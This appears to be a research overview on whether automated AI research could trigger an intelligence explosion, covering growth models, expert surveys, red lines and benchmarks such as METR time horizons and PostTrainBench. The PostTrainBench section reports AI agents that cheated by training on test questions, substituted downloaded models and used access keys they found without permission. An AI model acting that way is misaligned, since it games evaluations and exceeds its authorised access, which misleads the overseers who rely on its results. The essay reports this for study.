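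A deeper problem is that economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that an infinite number of them would finish everything in five minutes. In reality, they would still have to wait for experiments to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also judges the evidence on r inconclusive, but recommends preparing for acceleration because r could well be high enough to cause it.

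### Whether thinking can replace chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If automation multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers might have no chips to run their experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking more, for instance to choose better experiments.

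Whitfill and Wu used the elasticity of substitution as their measure. If it is above 1, labor can replace computing power, and progress accelerates under the same condition as before, when λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became *easier* to find as software improved. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

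They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the companies' mix of staff and chips changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The result depended on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computation, the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips was 2.58, so labor could easily replace chips. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor could hardly replace chips.

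The data behind the second result are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures on research computing for each company and year, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training. As they acknowledge, this effectively holds the number of large experiments constant. The data can therefore hardly show what happens when that number changes. The one-third figure may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

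Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which labor can partly replace chips. Based on how companies divide their spending, they attribute about two thirds of research output to computing power. Adding labor alone then brings only a third of the benefit, which divides their estimates of r by three and puts all of them below 1.

A ceiling on the speed of research could still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered a case in which labor and chips are mild complements. In that case, progress could not accelerate forever, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software improve about 30 times as fast. No company will have an unlimited supply, so 30 is an upper bound, but even a tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress in a year.

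Fixed hardware might limit the benefit of discoveries as well as the experiments that lead to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that continued, an automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips would find methods it could not fully exploit. But companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building ever larger clusters. Researchers who expected to have the same chips for years would look for methods that worked well on them. Barnett's cap on training might similarly slow the search for better algorithms, or only redirect it toward algorithms that work below the cap.

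### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have reduced the problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. The approach is harder to use in biology, where feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

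Some research tasks may also resist automation, and how much they slow the rest depends partly on the strength of the bottleneck. This is one of three factors that Jones (2025), an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, uses to predict how much AI will speed up a field. The other two are the share of tasks that AI can do and how productive it is at them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a growth model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. The usual equation lacks this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency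 improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

When people still do a tenth of the work, the tenfold limit holds only if more work on one task can never make up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes in the baseline case that it partly can, and the model's formula then gives a ceiling of about 370 times the output of the human staff alone. Reaching that ceiling would take unlimited AI labor, but research can still speed up greatly while people do a small part of it.

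Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both versions of r exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs.

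Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and METR's tasks may not be typical of research work. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest, so better data on efficiency growth would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on all the other inputs combined.

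*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Its model includes hardware and the wider economy. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth, a mathematical singularity, within six years. The condition that automation spreads quickly enough is important because nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

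### How short the loop can get

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months. If every doubling had to wait for a new three-month training run, the nine doublings would take about 29 months and the pace would never exceed 1.5 times its starting level.

Developers can get around this by improving a model after its initial training, or by making more than one doubling's worth of progress between runs. They might also shorten the runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past.

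In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what happens if the runs cannot be shortened indefinitely. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so any r above 1 sends software quality to infinity by a definite date. But real improvement comes in steps, and if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit in before any date. Software quality then stays finite, however large each finite improvement is.

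This rules out a literal singularity, which few researchers expected, but not a dangerous acceleration. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people in AI research, continue at a much faster exponential rate once the time between AI generations stopped falling, and then level off near some limit. He notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring many of the dangers.

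Other loops take longer. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking equipment takes decades. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50%, compared with 65% for the loop that designs better chips and 80% for the loop in which robots build more chips. So the loops most likely to keep accelerating would also give governments the most time to respond.

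### Self-sustaining acceleration

The worked cases begin after full automation, but Cunningham and colleagues place the dangerous line at "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. The fast pace of recent progress does not by itself meet this definition, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at an enormous rate.

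They calculate whether the condition holds by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one on the next pass through the loop. AI that greatly helps human researchers could push the product past 1 without full automation, and even fully automated research could fall short if ideas became harder to find too quickly.

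Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

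To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit from AI was close to zero, so productivity grew by about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is too high, in which case the actual gain per point is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point is rising.

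The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because the threshold depends on other estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. With the higher figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI research would already have crossed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. They assume that research effort triples each year, but it may be growing faster, in which case each unit of effort achieves less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

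### A sharp line that may look gradual

In the equations, self-sustaining acceleration begins at an exact threshold, above which the growth rate rises as software improves instead of falling. But crossing the threshold need not cause an abrupt change. If λ exceeded β by only 0.05 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would be about five days shorter, a difference too small to detect with existing measurements. The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is weak here, because physicists can measure how close a reactor is to the critical point, whereas estimates of r differ several-fold.

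AI research could also cross the line temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. For example, if the low-level programs that run on chips already reach half their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their speed. Progress might accelerate until such gains run out, then slow down.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. An r above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, which are easier to observe.

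Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a poor candidate for a point of no return. If the product barely exceeded 1, years might pass before anyone lost the ability to respond. A one-time thirtyfold speed-up could remove that ability without being self-sustaining. The time left to respond depends on how fast AI is improving, and that speed is also easier to measure than whether the improvement would sustain itself.

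### Whether it requires superintelligence

In these models, progress can accelerate without superintelligence. Chan and colleagues assume AI researchers at the level of human experts. If all the gains come from making AI cheaper to run, the copies multiply but get no smarter, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". The models place the acceleration before superintelligence partly by assumption, because they begin when AI reaches expert level.

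Cunningham and colleagues' model requires even less of an AI system. It separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for AI research to speed itself up depends only on the narrow capabilities, so a system could meet it even if a shortage of data kept the system mediocre at medicine or politics.

The models provide much less evidence about whether the acceleration would lead to superintelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. There may be plenty of room for improvement, though. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before reaching its limits. The nine doublings in the accelerating case amount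 to fewer than three factors of ten.

Even an acceleration that stopped there could defeat a cap on training. If software quality means training efficiency, as it does in the 4.5-month estimate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 200 after 17 months. In the fading case it would still take about 12,500 chips, which inspectors would be much more likely to find.

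## What AI researchers and company staff expect

Nobody can yet measure the inputs to the growth models well enough to tell whether automated research would speed up or fade. AI researchers know the work machines would have to take over, so their expectations are another kind of evidence, although many have a stake in the answer.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed and spoke to the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics (five of them PhD students), and five came from other businesses and nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

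Field read the transcripts and tagged recurring ideas. To classify each person's overall position, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to Anthropic's model Claude with fixed instructions. The counts are approximate because Field developed the tags alone and the team did not measure whether a second reader would have agreed. For example, the researchers write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to keep their best research models for internal use, but in the results they count only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Of the other 10, six gave mixed answers and four expected public release.

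Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reasons were that it would amplify every other risk (18 transcripts) and that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it (17).

Yet 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have considered the risk severe while doubting that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that it would be as fast as others expect. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good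 ones from bad.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company scientist who expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said that they discussed these scenarios regularly, with encouragement from their leaders, and one described seeing past objections to AI progress turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. Skeptics said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Some participants added that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so it is unclear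 from the interviews whether company staff are more confident because of what they have seen at work or because confident people applied for the jobs.

The study's percentages also don't show what AI researchers in general believe, so the participants' reasons are more useful. Seven participants were included because they had published on the subject, and people who find it absurd may be less likely to spend an hour discussing it. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about it.

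### The division over red lines

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One optional question asked about a treaty that would ban AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. Participants were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

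A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry, but nobody knows how to measure it. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a model might reach the score and still be a poor researcher, or speed up research a great deal without reaching it. The compute cap in MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness, since it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. This is a good reason to revise a red line regularly or set it with a margin, but a weaker reason to have none, since a vague one can't be enforced at all.

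Participants also worried about enforcement. A company researcher said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify.

Others feared stopping useful work too early. One company scientist argued that automated AI research might turn out to be no big deal, in which case a ban would have done harm by blocking progress. He thought any fixed threshold chosen earlier would have looked "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company scientist shared this concern but also warned that a red line set too late is useless when people need it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent.

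If a point of no return exists, stopping too late is the worse mistake, because nobody can undo it. But a premature ban also does permanent harm, such as deaths that an earlier medical advance would have prevented, and governments do not always repeal rules that are no longer needed. How early to set the limit therefore depends on how likely the danger is, and the participants disagreed about that.

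Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They and others suggested that companies report how far they have automated their research and reveal more about the models they use internally. Such reports would let governments adapt as they learn, but would not slow development by themselves. Enforcing a red line would also require these reports, so the two are not strict alternatives.

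### A dispute that evidence may not settle

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts from companies, government, universities and civil society for a closed workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now. Participants disagreed widely about how likely it is, and they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

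| Picture | What automation does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next | AI becomes far more capable than people, who drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of the research, but the gains are too small to build on each other | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks but never manages others | The remaining human tasks hold progress to a manageable pace |
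| Expanding pie | AI automates old tasks, but progress keeps requiring new human ones | Progress may be very fast, with people still central |

Both optimists and skeptics about rapid progress could explain away contrary evidence. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, a skeptic could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automated a larger share of research tasks, the optimist could see the start of a compounding process. The skeptic could answer that AI was taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and would just reach the hard ones sooner.

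These views make different predictions. If human researchers kept finding new work as AI took over their old work, that would support the expanding pie over the explosion. But the evidence may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from software engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy, and they warn that signs of progress on the hardest tasks might appear only shortly before full automation. A government that waited for the experts to agree could miss its chance to act.

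Workshop participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need new data and slow trial and error in each new field, so large effects outside the companies would come some time after automation inside them. That delay would give society time to adapt, but it would not stop a compute cap from becoming less effective.

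### A forecasting pilot

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to find out which evidence would change people's minds. The main question was how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

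The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so that result would close most of the gap between the groups. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, which many of them already expected by 2027.

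The groups still disagreed widely about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey covered four extreme events, including a catastrophe on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme events.

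The pilot had only 18 participants, so a few different answers could have moved these medians considerably, and individuals differed by orders of magnitude on several questions. METR also cautions that the eight experts do not represent the field. Still, the pilot suggests that people who agree about acceleration can disagree about danger, so better measurements of AI research would resolve only part of the dispute.

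### Clark's estimate

In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter from the first half of 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant that a leading model could train its own successor autonomously. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He based the estimate on public information, mainly the rapid rise in AI's scores on tests of coding, reproducing papers and improving other models.

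Clark argues that the field advances mostly by making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI could do this even without being creative, though progress would be slower than with new insights. This argument may underrate new ideas, which can matter a great deal even if they are rare. One of Clark's own examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made AI research dramatically more efficient. He gives automated AI research a lower chance of arriving in 2027 because AI had not yet shown this kind of creativity in a major way. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, he says, that would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

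Clark (2026) has since reported evidence on both sides in *Import AI 467*. He discussed a test in which human researchers rejected two papers written by an AI agent, and wrote that weak creativity could delay full automation. He also reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. This was a large advance on his earlier essay, which described an AI system that tried about 700 problems and produced only one solution that the mathematicians found interesting. Clark still thought it unclear whether AI could choose worthwhile questions for itself.

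Clark's 60% is compatible with the METR experts' 20%. If a model first trained its successor late in 2028, there would be almost no time for a threefold acceleration before 2029, and full automation might not triple the pace anyway. Clark's forecast is for full automation, and Barnett's point of no return could come before that.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It adds that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories do not ask for a pause, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop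 tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. By early August the total was about 1,337, according to Clark, who signed it himself. The list can't be treated as a poll, because nearly half of the first signatories came from one company, nobody recorded how many people declined, and it includes recruiters and sales staff as well as scientists.

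The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that signers did not have to agree on much. In the comments published with the letter, one OpenAI employee feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An Anthropic employee did not consider the current pace dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only thing. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk", much like the forecaster in the interviews. The letter shows that many senior people take the danger seriously enough to want a way to slow down, but it gives no probability or date for that danger.

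Commercial interest could bias such statements in either direction. A company that claims to be close to automating research may attract investors, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI in June while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Coordinated restraint could also protect the companies already ahead. But a slowdown would cost their employees money, many of whom own shares. Asking for the ability to slow down is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the letter is only modest evidence that the signatories would accept the loss.

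### What insiders know and what events have overtaken

Company staff do know things that outsiders don't. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote in his comment on the letter that the models do more of the work every month and have significantly sped up progress. He added that he did not know whether or where this would stop. Insiders are probably more reliable about which tasks AI now does than about how much faster the whole process has become. In introducing its own survey on the benefits of AI tools, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

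The 2025 forecasts also became dated quickly. Field and colleagues asked participants which milestones would change their minds about an intelligence explosion. One professor's milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for AI research. Within a year, AI models had rebuilt existing programs of 16,000 and 61,000 lines without seeing the original code, as Clark reported in July 2026. One task took a model 14 hours, while the test's designers thought it would take a person two to 17 weeks.

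This doesn't exactly match the professor's milestone, because copying the behavior of a finished program is easier than designing a new one. Nor does a single long task establish a time horizon of 40 hours, the milestone a company scientist had named. Most of the people interviewed in 2025 would still have found these results remarkable, but the argument continued. Clark was still asking the following month whether AI had the creativity to do research on its own. The 10,000-line milestone was about as concrete as a red line could be, and AI came close to it or passed it without researchers agreeing that anything dangerous had begun.

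## Controlled tests of how well AI systems do AI research

The milestones in those interviews were informal, and nobody had decided beforehand how to check them. In a controlled test, an evaluator gives every AI system the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the results by a fixed rule. Human experts often attempt the tasks too. If scores rose steadily toward a level that experts agreed was dangerous, governments could notice the trend and act before anyone reached that level.

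### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli's growth model used to estimate capability, is the best-known measure of this kind. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the practical meaning of ordinary benchmark scores was unclear.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times or, where METR has no reliable times, an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR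 fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed in four out of five attempts. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, roughly 14 times shorter. These figures are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its analysis soon afterwards.

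A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals also come to the tasks without any background on them, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

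### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Between GPT-4 and the early Mythos model, the time horizon grew about 240-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months on average. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but METR's updated figures in November showed no slowdown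 yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between one person and another would make the individual horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The analysis could not rule out one bias in the trend, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

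METR's curve also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are nearly as easy for AI systems as two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was at the low end of that easier range, so some of the growth just after GPT-4 may overstate the progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumed, so Fithian's objection does not explain the recent growth.

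### Running out of tasks

When METR added the early Mythos model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of the 228 tasks were very long. A model that completes nearly all the tasks has a long horizon, but the test cannot measure how long. METR had added longer tasks in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already called the expanded set "nearly saturated".

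Longer tasks are expensive to build because each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full week. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that several researcher-years had gone into measuring how long people take on the older tasks, and that the data was still incomplete. The commenter expected the difficulty to grow exponentially while the results became less meaningful, partly because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. An AI researcher on a month-long project talks to colleagues, revises the goal and depends on earlier work, so a test without these elements does not resemble the job.

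*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems' research abilities are getting harder to measure. METR extended its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The time horizon of a working week is less well supported than the earlier figures, because it depends more on estimates and less on timed human attempts.

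### Tests built from AI research

Most of METR's tasks are ordinary technical work, but other tests are closer to what AI companies do. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents soon stopped improving when given more time. METR later included RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon tests.

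A newer test covers all of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a text-predicting base model to follow instructions and be useful. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agents had to find their own training data and write all the code. The test combined four base models with seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, health advice and creative writing.

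In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's coding and began training it on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out with less than four hours left. The agent cut the examples to 20,000, finished a shorter training run, tracked down a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and then trained the model again on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62.

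On average, the base models scored 7.5%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The official versions, which the base models' makers had post-trained, scored 51.1%. Base models given a few worked examples, but no training, scored 18.1%, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching models the expected answer format.

Agents did better on some narrow targets. In one case, an agent trained Google's Gemma model to make correct calls to software tools 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had an easier goal, since it only had to do well on one benchmark while Google was building a general-purpose assistant. But the agents had only ten chip-hours, and official post-training takes thousands. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show whether agents are better or worse than human teams, but it can show how quickly agents improve.

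AI agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score a few months later. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper on automating post-training, gives results for newer agents on one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% and Kimi K3 scored 30.3%, compared with 44.8% for the official version of the model. These scores are not comparable with the earlier averages across four models, but the best agent is now fairly close to the official version of this one. The largest remaining gap is in creative writing, where the agent scored 13.6% and the official version 49.2%.

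Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check runs for copied test data or substituted models, and gave any flagged run the base model's score. Undetected cheating would make the agents look better at research than they are.

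Developers have also begun to train agents for this kind of task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to produce many post-training problems and use agents' attempts at them to train new models. Such training could raise scores on PostTrainBench faster than it improves general research ability. But it might also make agents more useful for post-training real models, in which case the higher scores would partly reflect a real improvement.

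### Whole research projects

Research involves more than raising a given score, and two demonstrations in spring 2026 covered more of the process. In March, *Nature* published a paper on the AI Scientist, a system developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers. The system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the conferences that host them.

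In April, Anthropic published results from an automated researcher that worked on "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Chan and colleagues note that the AI's solutions were better than those of human experts. But people had chosen the problem, and a computer could score each method by how much of the stronger model's ability it brought out. An agent can test many ideas and keep the best when a computer can score them, but not when nobody can say what a good result would look like.

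In its November update, METR tried to test this harder kind of work. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

Chan and colleagues, by contrast, give evidence that AI systems in some situations predict better than experts which research ideas will work. An AI with this skill could save a company many failed experiments even if people still supplied the ideas. The skill is also easier to train and test because an experiment eventually shows whether a prediction was right, whereas judging whether a new evaluation is useful still takes an expert's opinion.

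### Why a high score may bring a small gain

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. They listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The best models then had time horizons of about an hour, so models can score respectably on tests and still slow developers down in practice. The developers' misjudgment is also a reason to distrust reports from company engineers that AI has made them several times as productive.

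That slowdown no longer applies to current tools. METR's *Progress Report* describes a follow-up study in which newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. The new data probably understated the gain, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task hard to interpret. METR concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

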